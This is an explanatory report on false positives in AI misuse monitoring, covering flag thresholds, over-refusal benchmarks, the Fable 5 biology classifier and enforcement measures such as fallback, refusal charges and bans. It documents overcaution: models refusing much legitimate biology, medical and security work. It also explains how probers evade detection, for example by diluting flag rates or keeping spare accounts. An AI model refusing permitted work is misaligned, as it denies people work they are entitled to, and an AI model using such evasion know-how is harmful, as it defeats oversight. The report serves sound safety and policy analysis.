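Small error rates per request become large ones per account. If each honest request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a user who sends 1,000 requests has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

of receiving at least one. A rule that acts on the first flag would therefore catch most of these users. Waiting for five flags cuts their risk to about 0.4%, but someone who sends 10,000 requests still has a 97% chance of reaching five. Unless old flags expire, a fixed count will eventually catch the most active honest users.

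Suppose one account has 50 flags in 1,000 requests and another has 40 in 200. The first has more flags, but its rate is 5% and the second's is 20%. The first could easily belong to a security engineer whose daily work touches on blocked subjects, while a much larger share of the second user's requests fall near the refusal boundary.

Network security offers some evidence for using rates. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studied outside computers that try one network address after another in search of a weak machine. The share of connections that failed separated known hostile computers from the rest much better than the number that failed, which worked poorly partly because some computers scan much faster than others. At one of the two laboratories in the study, about 99.5% of the hostile computers had reached only inactive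 addresses, though a firewall accounted for some of that.

A refusal is weaker evidence of an attack than a failed network connection, because honest chatbot users often cannot tell in advance which questions the model will refuse, while honest visitors to a network usually know the address they want. A researcher who tests refusals may have the highest refusal rate of all.

A rate also means almost nothing when it comes from very few requests. One flag in two requests is a rate of 50%. An attacker can dilute a rate, too. The user with 40 flags in 200 requests could add 800 harmless questions and bring it down to 4%. Calculating the rate within each subject partly fixes this, because questions about recipes then don't offset questions about poisons.

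Averaging suspicion scores can hide persistence in the same way. Corll points out that if every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and after twenty, so a threshold of 0.7 never triggers. Corll's formula instead starts with the highest score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of messages that look suspicious, so this conversation scores 0.95. The formula also adds 0.7, enough to trigger a block by itself, after three successive pairs of closely similar messages. An honest user who resends a long question three times could therefore trigger a block without using any suspicious phrases.

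### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a more principled way to combine signs. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attacker) / P(evidence | honest user).

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio, which the previous section used to measure a signal's strength. For the imaginary service, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 9,999 before any evidence. A flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.005 = 180, and a flag surviving review has a further ratio of 0.80/0.02 = 40. Multiplying the three gives odds of 0.72 to 1, the same 42% as before. When attackers are compared only with researchers and security workers, the ratios fall to 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 and 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, so a flag that survives review multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by only 2.4.

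Assume the odds of an attack start at about 1 to 10,000, and that the signs are independent and each ten times as likely in an attack as otherwise. Three signs then raise the chance of an attack to about 9%, four to about 50%, and five to about 91%.

The same rule corrects a classifier trained on an unrealistic mix of users. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the correction assuming that the base rate has changed but the behavior of attackers and honest users has not. Suppose half the accounts in a classifier's training data were attackers, and it gives a new account a 99% chance of being one. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected chance is about 1%.

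A developer can apply Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, using a sequential test of the kind the statistician Abraham Wald developed. The easiest way is to keep a running score by adding the base-10 logarithms of the ratios. An account starts at −4, and a score of 0 means even odds. A sign with a ratio of 10 adds 1, and signs of innocence lower the score. Rewording a refused request, with its invented ratio of 1.5 from the last section, would add only 0.18, while accepting the refusal would subtract 0.6. The developer acts if the score passes an upper limit, drops the matter if it falls below a lower limit, and keeps watching in between.

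Jung and colleagues used a test of this kind and could usually identify a hostile scanner after four or five connection attempts. Monitoring a chatbot will probably take longer because the signs are weaker. Being able to wait is useful, since acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this problem and proposes responses based on waiting times.

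### Why flags from one project are not independent

The four signs bring the odds to even only if each adds new information. Suppose a toxicologist starts studying a poison and receives four flags in a week. The first flag has a ratio of 10, but anyone working on that poison is likely to receive more. If an honest user in that position has an 80% chance of each further flag and an attacker has a 90% chance, each of those flags has a ratio of only 1.125. Together, the four flags multiply the odds by about 14 instead of 10,000, so the chance that the toxicologist is an attacker is about 0.14% instead of 50%.

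Dependence also changes who receives the false flags. An average rate of 0.1% per request could mean that every honest user has the same small risk, or that 98% of users are never flagged and the other 2% are flagged on one request in twenty. In the second case, only 2% of users would be flagged over 1,000 requests, instead of the 63% in the earlier calculation, but each of them would receive about 50 flags.

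A developer can reduce the problem by counting a cluster of similar flags as one, or by giving each further flag on the same subject less weight. Either change also slows detection of an attacker who works on a single project. Elkan notes that methods which assume independence tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. He recommends finding the threshold from data instead. For account monitoring, that means checking how often accounts with a given score turned out to belong to attackers, which requires many confirmed cases.

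### From the costs of error to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an attacker, F the cost of acting against an honest user, and M the harm that acting against an attacker would prevent. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when

p ≥ F / (F + M).

Ling and Sheng (2008) give this formula in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. It can justify acting against someone who is probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

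Suppose an unchecked attacker does 1,000 units of harm. A temporary check prevents 900 of them, but the delay does 1 unit of harm to an honest user. A ban prevents all 1,000 but does 500 units of harm to an honest user. Compared with doing nothing, the check is worthwhile when the probability that the user is an attacker is above 1/901, or about 0.1%, and the ban is worthwhile when it is above 500/1,500, or about 33%.

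But the developer can also run a check instead of banning the account or doing nothing. Compared with the check, a ban prevents only 100 more units of harm if the user is an attacker and causes 499 more if the user is honest, so a ban is better only when the probability of an attacker exceeds 499/599, or 83%. The detector's 1.8% precision is easily enough to justify a check. The 42% after review would seem to justify a ban if the alternative were doing nothing, but it is far below 83%, and the more realistic 22% is too low to justify a ban over either alternative. If banning a researcher also deprives the public of a safety finding, and the total harm is 2,000 units, the threshold for that account rises to 95%.

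For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI uses human review and warnings before it temporarily suspends an individual end user of a business customer.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates used to set them. As Ling and Sheng explain, doubling the share of attackers has the same effect on the decision as doubling the cost of a miss, so a large error in the base rate is as harmful as an equally large error in the costs. If the true base rate were 1 in 100,000, the detector's precision would be 0.18% and the check would be barely worthwhile. At 1 in a million, the check would not be worthwhile. A developer cannot look up the base rate, because it includes attackers the developer has not found.

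### Signs of a badly set threshold

A threshold that is too low usually causes a backlog first. Reviewing the service's roughly 50,000 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about four years. Review quality then suffers, because reviewers who find fewer than two attackers in every hundred accounts may start dismissing flags without reading them. Axelsson thought that security staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, and that even a 50% share of false alarms would be intolerable if there were 100 to investigate.

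A threshold that is too high is harder to notice, because it produces few flags and most of them are correct. High precision may just mean that the system catches only careless attackers. Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts hardly helps, because a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the 100 attackers the detector missed. Two more useful checks are examining accounts just below the threshold and having red-teamers run test attacks to count how many the system flags.

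A threshold can also fail when traffic changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the software tools that their detector had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Resetting the threshold to restore the usual number of alerts did not reliably fix the problem. After such a reset, another of their detectors caught only 12–27% of attacks in unfamiliar subject areas, down from 68% in familiar ones. A steady number of flags after a developer launches a new coding product therefore doesn't mean that the threshold still works.

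Small adjustments can have sudden effects too. Corll raised the weight given to persistence from 0.375 to 0.400, and the share of attacks caught jumped from 77% to 90% because a whole class of them crossed the threshold together. False positives barely changed, but nearly all the harmless conversations had already been marked as non-toxic. A similar adjustment could flag many honest toxicologists or security engineers at once.

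Complaints and successful appeals can reveal that a threshold is too low. A burst of complaints from one profession after an update would suggest this, and one laboratory in the study by Jung and colleagues discovered its wrongful blocks mainly through complaints to the help desk. But a lack of complaints is weak reassurance, since some people who lose access switch to another service.

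## How often legitimate users are blocked or flagged

The last section used invented error rates. Measured rates range from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%, mostly because they come from very different kinds of requests. Some studies use test sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. Developers count blocks across ordinary traffic, where most people never mention a poison or an exploit. Other studies use requests from the work of specialists, such as biologists and network defenders. A rate measured on one of these groups doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

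Nearly all the published figures cover blocked requests or sessions. Developers disclose far less about how many legitimate users' accounts they mistakenly flag or ban.

### Test sets built to look dangerous

XSTest (2024) is the usual test for over-refusal, which means refusing requests that a model should answer. It contains 250 safe prompts, written by hand in ten categories, and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe counterparts. One safe prompt is about how to "kill" a process, meaning to stop a running program. Another asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. A model that reacts to the words alone will refuse these prompts, and one that answers everything will fail on the unsafe ones.

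In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the safe prompts, but only 76.0% of the unsafe ones. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies, because searching for stock phrases can miss a polite refusal that changes the subject.

A later test set, OR-Bench, applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's creators tested 32 models and found that the more safety-aligned ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

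A defence can cause few refusals on ordinary tasks but many on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on LLaDA-8B, a small open model. Without any added defence, the model refused none of a sample of science, maths and programming tasks, but it refused 12.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. With a safety reminder added to each request, it refused 0.9% of the ordinary tasks, and its refusals on XSTest rose by 8.34 percentage points. With a specially optimised piece of text added instead, it refused 0.2% of the ordinary tasks, and its refusals on XSTest rose by 16.11 points over the undefended model.

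The team used about 180 XSTest prompts, so those increases are roughly 15 and 29 extra refusals, and their exact size is uncertain. WildGuard, an automated classifier, judged the replies.

The defences that caused the extra refusals gave only moderate protection. Jailbreaks still succeeded 28% of the time against the reminder and 43% against the optimised text, compared with 63% against the undefended model. The team's own detector checks the model's internal state before the model answers. It cut the success rate to 3.3% and added only 3.3 percentage points of refusals on XSTest, so better protection doesn't always require more over-refusal.

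Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found a similar gap in jailbreak detectors. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on prompts from OR-Bench that look alarming but are harmless. SelfDefend, which uses a language model to judge each request, flagged 55% of these. Some other detectors stayed near 5%. The team's own detector flagged 2%, though its reference examples included some prompts of this kind.

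Training on alarming but harmless prompts helped some detectors more than others. The share of these prompts that SelfDefend flagged fell to 26%, and it still caught 99% of the jailbreaks. But another detector, SaP, which had already flagged few of these prompts before the training, went from catching 73% of jailbreaks to 41%.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set their detector to flag 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. They expect false positives to be negligible in real use, where harmless requests are less ambiguous. That is plausible for most users, but a security engineer may routinely send requests that resemble XSTest prompts.

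### Network defenders, and whether stating authorisation helps

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the exercise was authorised, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

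These rates are probably too high because the team detected refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the phrase search counted 50%. The models are also old, and current ones may behave quite differently.

In this study, the models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others, although one might expect defenders to get more help by explaining that their work is authorised. The comparison is weak by itself, because students may be more likely to mention their role when a request sounds dangerous.

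The team therefore had a language model rewrite prompts to remove these statements, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves made refusals more likely, perhaps because attackers often make similar false claims. But the rewriting sometimes changed other details too. One rewrite turned a tool to "train our cyber athletes" into a tool to "enhance our skills". Chance could also explain part of the fall, since a refused prompt sometimes succeeds when it is sent again unchanged.

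Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authority. The other percentages in the paper imply that this figure rests on only about ten prompts. The study therefore gives defenders some reason not to rely on stating their authority, but it doesn't establish how much doing so raises the refusal rate.

### Protein designers

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench to test how well models distinguish harmless biology from risky biology. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each with three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In May 2026, the team ran each prompt five times on 19 models and had panels of other language models judge the replies.

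On the human proteins, where the target gave no reason for concern, the models refused 20% of attempts overall, but the rate varied widely by model. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while thirteen models refused 6% or less.

Refusal rates also varied by type of task. On human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. How often a biologist is refused would therefore depend heavily on their speciality, even with the same company's models.

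A low refusal rate on harmless requests can mean that a model rarely refuses anything, including harmful requests. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none of the harmless requests, but each also refused only 1 of 75 attempts at a separate set of requests designed to be plainly harmful.

To measure how well a model separates the harmless version from the riskiest one, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

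J = share of riskiest requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

Each model's score on this test is the share of the riskiest requests it refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 (0.817 − 0.030). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6. Both Claude models refused all the riskiest requests, but Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless ones, compared with 33% for Opus 4.6.

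A high J doesn't prove that a model treats specialists well. The riskiest versions in the main test keep a legitimate research purpose, so a vaccine researcher could reasonably call some refusals of those versions mistakes.

### Ordinary traffic

Blocks are much rarer across all users because most people ask about other things. Classifiers that cover narrower subjects interrupt fewer people. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers using written rules about allowed and forbidden content, and they at first covered a narrow range of weapons questions. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that one version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, they reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of these refusals may have been correct, but honest users probably sent most of the refused requests because attackers are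 so rare.

Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with much broader safeguards. Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow block on bioweapons questions, because newer models could do more real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that its safeguards across all subjects triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

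That figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for the earlier classifiers. It also covers everyone who used the model, including the many people who never asked about biology.

### How Fable 5 handled biology at launch

Outside testers found much higher rates when they asked about science. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. An unsigned test from launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used multiple-choice exam questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight sets of biomedical questions for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*.

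| Tester | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in which any safeguard triggered | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fallbacks on a broad set of economically useful tasks | About 8%, mostly on science questions |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Blocks on 120 exam questions in eight subjects | 36% overall; 100% in high-school biology |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Refusals on biomedical questions | 8.0% to 99.4% on six of the eight sets |
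| Vals AI | Refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Some of the questions blocked in the exam test were harmless, such as one about natural selection in giraffes. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology, so the classifier apparently did not reliably distinguish schoolwork from research. It blocked none of the 45 questions in maths, philosophy and econometrics. The rates for individual subjects are rough because each had only 15 questions, but Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the test.

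The test also found no blocks on 15 computer-security questions, although Vals AI reported almost complete refusal in cybersecurity. This is probably because exam questions cover concepts rather than how to carry out an attack.

Okonkwo and colleagues found the highest refusal rate on RareBench, in which a model must name ten possible rare diseases from a list of a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, it refused 17.4% of questions, and 92% of the refused questions covered basic science that students learn before clinical training. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions.

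In the RareBench prompt, the team told the model that it was assisting a specialist physician. When they removed this statement and asked again, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. It refused nearly all cases from a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders, but only about half from one with many adult autoimmune diseases. The paper reports these two rates for the original prompt, but the case counts match the run without the statement. The team could not find a rule that explained all the refusals.

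In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues tried four other ways of introducing the task. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, compared with 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. Neither study tested a claim of authorisation, but both suggest that changing the framing does little to get past Anthropic's biology safeguards.

Okonkwo and colleagues were also puzzled that none of their 1,945 refused questions seemed to reach a fallback model. According to Anthropic's help page, customers who connect their own software to the model must turn fallback on themselves, which would explain this. The same false positive can therefore leave a person using the Claude app with a somewhat weaker answer and a hospital's software with none.

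### The August rewrite

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology classifier to allow many more harmless questions. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology fallbacks by roughly 85%, as mentioned in the first section.

People with everyday health questions and people learning about biology benefited most. Fable 5 could then help many more users understand symptoms or interpret lab results, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. But Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

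Many professional biology requests to Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 are still rerouted to another model, now Opus 5. Anthropic's help page lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples for both Fable models. Anthropic doesn't recommend either one for professional biology research or drug development.

LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that it still refused many harmless tasks. On most of the company's test sets, the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. In a typical mid-task refusal, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of mid-task refusals, it had opened a particular type of data file, which suggests the data may have triggered the block.

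Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the rewrite. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Any classifier can reduce false positives by blocking less, so without those figures a reader cannot tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard.

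### Software work

False positives did not fall in every subject. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch. When it restored access on July 1, it said that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

There is little public evidence about the size of this increase. A small blog, rentierdigital, reports that the BridgeMind project reran its coding tests after the model's return. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8, and the project scored each as zero. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Twelve tasks are far too few to estimate a rate for programmers generally, but the result shows how easily blocked requests can look like a loss of ability in test scores.

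On its help page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work, even though the models can assist with routine tasks. The page gives no percentage.

### What an average can hide

A rate below 5% can be accurate and still be useless to a biologist. Suppose 3% of all sessions involve biology and the safeguards interrupt every one of them, while they interrupt 1% of other sessions. The overall rate is

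0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 4.0%.

The developer could truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions run without interruption, although no biologist ever has one.

A large drop in fallbacks can also miss the people with the greatest need. Suppose 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks come from everyday questions and 15 from professional research. If a new classifier allows all the everyday questions and none of the research, fallbacks fall by 85%, but the researchers are no better off. These numbers are invented, but the example fits the pattern Anthropic describes, in which health questions benefited most and toxicology questions still trigger fallbacks.

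The definition of a false positive can hide the same problem. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, copying of its models and AI development. That could well be true by its own definition, but that definition leaves out the toxicologist's diverted questions, as the first section explained.

The same concentration can occur among AI developers. Anthropic at first hid a restriction on AI-development work from users. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect about 30% or more of their requests. After deciding to make the restriction visible, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives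 while it refined the classifiers.

Developers could make these figures more useful by publishing them separately for different kinds of work. A company that has verified some users as biologists or security workers could report how often it blocks each group's requests and how often it flags their accounts.

Request-level rates are even less informative about safety researchers. None of the studies above measures how often systems block or flag researchers' work, and a refusal may be the result a researcher hoped to see. A researcher who sends 300 harmful test prompts and receives 300 refusals may have no complaint, but it is a false positive if the developer then treats the account as an attacker's.

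## Responding to a flag: extra checks, weaker models, charges and bans

The harm from a false positive depends on how the developer responds to the flag. A wrongly flagged toxicologist might wait a few extra seconds for an answer or might lose the account. The response also determines how much an attacker loses and how much a prober learns.

### From closer monitoring to a ban

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to harshest. The last column is a suggestion based on the consequences of error discussed earlier, not any company's rule.

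| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user | Cost to a researcher | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Later misuse is easier to catch | Less privacy | The company under test may see unpublished methods | A few flags |
| Extra checks before answers | Delay | Delay | Delay, which adds up over a large test | A few flags, even if most such accounts are innocent |
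| Weaker model or stricter refusals | Loss of the most capable help | Worse answers or more refusals | Results that describe a different model or setting | For one request, a classifier's decision; for a whole account, repeated flags, with similar ones counted once |
| Charge for refused requests | Small unless the attack is very large | Usually small | Grows with the size of the test | A classifier that rarely blocks legitimate requests |
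| Warning | Little, and it reveals the suspicion | Worry, but a chance to explain | May abandon the test, but has a chance to explain | A pattern that a person has reviewed |
| Temporary suspension | Delay, or the price of a new account | Days of lost work | An interrupted study | Human review and, unless harm seems imminent, an earlier warning |
| Ban | The price of a new account | Loss of the tool | Loss of access to the model under study | Several independent kinds of evidence, reviewed by a person |

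A ban can easily harm an honest user more than an attacker. Attackers who expect to lose accounts can prepare spares, and the distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. An honest user such as a hospital toxicologist probably has only one, in their own name.

In the earlier calculation, a ban was better than a temporary check only if the user was at least 83% likely to be an attacker. That assumed a ban prevents all 1,000 units of harm. If 5% of banned attackers return under new names and do the full harm, a ban prevents 950 units on average, only 50 more than the check, and the threshold rises to 499/549, or about 91%. If 10% return, the ban prevents no more harm than the check and never justifies the extra burden it puts on honest users. A developer should find out how often banned users come back before it relies on bans.

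### OpenAI's slower checks

OpenAI's mildest visible response is a delay. When its system selects a GPT-5.6 request for an additional check, the coding tool Codex displays a message that the check can take extra time. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI tells users that such a notice does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

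OpenAI may check everything a suspicious account sends to the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These checks are temporary but have no fixed end date.

A ten-second delay for additional checks hardly matters for a single question, but it would add about 83 minutes to an agent's task with 500 consecutive requests. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI leaves this choice to the user and says the control will not silently switch models.

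Checking every request from a flagged account gives a prober slightly less information than checking only some. A notice about the checks then shows only that the account is under suspicion, not which requests came near the refusal boundary. The prober still learns from whether each request is answered.

While GPT-6 Astra writes an answer, classifiers monitor its internal activity. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text and runs a separate check to decide whether to block it. An honest user whose answer passes may notice only a short pause.

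OpenAI can also stop a single conversation, without restricting the account, when a monitor suspects that Astra is doing something the user did not ask for, such as transferring sensitive data. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether it is safe to resume. This is a sensible approach to suspicious records that agents produce on their own, because it doesn't blame the account holder.

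### Errors, suspensions and permanent blocks

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models face stronger measures, and the procedure differs by subject. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5's safety checks for biology and chemistry, a customer whose traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the customer's access to the model.

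For cybersecurity, OpenAI may suspend access to a model for seven days once suspicious activity passes a threshold. During the suspension, requests return an error with the code cyber_policy. Under the biology procedure, OpenAI's customer instead gets a warning and about seven days to fix the problem. This is better for a business with one bad user, because it has time to find that person, but the cybersecurity procedure stops an attack sooner.

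OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual end user. It mentions neither when it describes suspending a whole organisation, although that can cut off thousands of innocent people. Given that potential harm, the organisation's case needs at least as much review.

The harshest measure against an individual is a complete block. In the biology guide, OpenAI says it blocks an end user's identifier when it has high confidence that the person has violated its policies. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails, and OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The whole organisation can also lose access after repeated violations. An irreversible block should require stronger evidence than an ordinary ban, since even a successful appeal might not restore the identifier.

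Researchers can also misread the cyber_policy error. For customers whose data OpenAI does not store, it can mean either that one request looked suspicious or that access has been suspended. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 test requests, and the model refuses 200 of the first 500 before OpenAI suspends the account. A script that counts every later error as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 70% instead of 40%.

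### Account enforcement for GPT-6 Astra

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a wider range of responses to accounts that reach its risk thresholds. It may monitor an account more closely, move it to a more restrictive setting, ask the user to apply for trusted access, limit the most advanced help with biology or cybersecurity, or suspend or ban the account.

Asking a flagged user to apply for trusted access is unusual because it allows for the possibility that the user is a professional. But it helps only those who can qualify, and an independent researcher or a virologist without an institutional account may not.

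OpenAI may also act on work that could be harmless if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Its examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits (combine several software flaws in one attack) or to get practical biology help that its policy forbids.

Escalation is better evidence of adversarial probing than rewording is, since an attacker who is making progress will usually need more specific help. But a toxicologist's questions also become more specific as a case develops, and a researcher might increase the level of harm from one request to the next, as in the study of self-predicted refusals that used five levels. The order of requests is therefore weak evidence unless the answers also build towards something harmful.

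OpenAI applies the stricter refusal boundary described in the first section to accounts it rates as higher risk, and its monitors now read more context for those accounts. This could create a feedback loop, because a security engineer on the stricter setting will receive more refusals and probably reword more requests. If the monitoring system counts either as a sign of probing, the stricter setting will itself raise the engineer's risk score. OpenAI can avoid this by checking whether the standard setting would have refused the same request.

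The stricter setting also makes research results harder to interpret. Two researchers could send the same questions to Astra and report different refusal rates because OpenAI rates their accounts differently. Unless OpenAI tells them which setting applies, neither can correct for the difference.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

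### Anthropic's visible fallback

When a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models is flagged, Anthropic usually switches the conversation to a weaker model. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users see a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on an Opus model unless the user switches back. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

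For a professional, a labelled answer from a weaker but still good model is often much better than a refusal. An attacker also gets an answer, but without the extra ability that made the stronger model dangerous. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough for the request, so the Opus models have their own safeguards.

Software that uses Claude directly receives more detail. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, a refusal normally includes the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and a short explanation. If the developer has turned fallback on, the response also includes the name of the model that answered.

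After a fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses name the model but lack the usual marker for a switch, so a researcher who looks only for the marker could mistake Opus's answers for Fable's. Heavy testing can also change the result, because the sender gets the original refusal once the fallback model reaches its usage limit.

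### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output. It says on its help page that the purpose is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, the charge applies to requests involving biology, the development of advanced language models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which Anthropic treats as a form of distillation. Refusals in cybersecurity and other areas are free if they come before any output. Anthropic says it chose the charged categories because they had few false positives.

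Users pay the normal input price for a refused request, with no added fine, so they can no longer probe for free. A refused request still costs less than an answered one because there is no output to pay for.

Silicon Canals, a news site, gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. Anthropic's guide includes a sample refusal with 412 input tokens. At that price and length, a refusal costs 412 × $10/1,000,000, or about 0.4 cents. The table applies this calculation to invented cases, assuming every request is refused in a charged category and no discounts apply.

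| Sender | Refused requests | Tokens per request | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker working by hand | 300 | 412 | $1.24 |
| Researcher with a 900-item test | 900 | 412 | $3.71 |
| Researcher with 10,000 prompts, each sent five times | 50,000 | 412 | $206 |
| Automated attack | 1,000,000 | 412 | $4,120 |
| Researcher testing 10,000 long agent records | 10,000 | 50,000 | $5,000 |

The charge is useful against cheap attacks at very large scale, but it distinguishes attackers from researchers poorly because it depends only on the number and length of requests. The attacker working by hand pays almost nothing, even though someone who wants one dangerous procedure may be the greater threat. The automated attack costs $4,120, which is unlikely to deter a well-funded group. A researcher who tests long records pays more than that to find out whether the safeguards work.

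The toxicologist also pays when the classifier blocks a question by mistake. A short question costs less than a cent, but one with 100,000 tokens of hospital guidelines attached would cost about a dollar each time it was blocked. If fallback is on, the weaker model's answer costs extra.

Anthropic refunds one part of this cost. Reusing text that a model has already processed costs less than processing it anew, but the fallback model has to process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how customers can avoid paying for that step twice. The credit expires five minutes after the refusal and does not cover refusals in batches (large sets of requests submitted together), so a researcher who runs a test as a batch and retries the refused items on Opus would get no refund.

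Refused requests count towards a customer's usage limits whether or not Anthropic charges for them. These limits slow automated probing in every category, but they slow a large research test just as much.

### Anthropic's bans

Bans are a large part of Anthropic's enforcement, with 11.4 million issued in the first half of 2026. The company says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that sophisticated attackers "continuously test our safeguards", which gives it good reason to act on persistent probing. Although researchers can calculate the price of a refusal to a fraction of a cent, the help page on Fable's fallbacks doesn't explain whether blocked requests can lead to a ban or how many it would take.

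### Fable 5's hidden restriction

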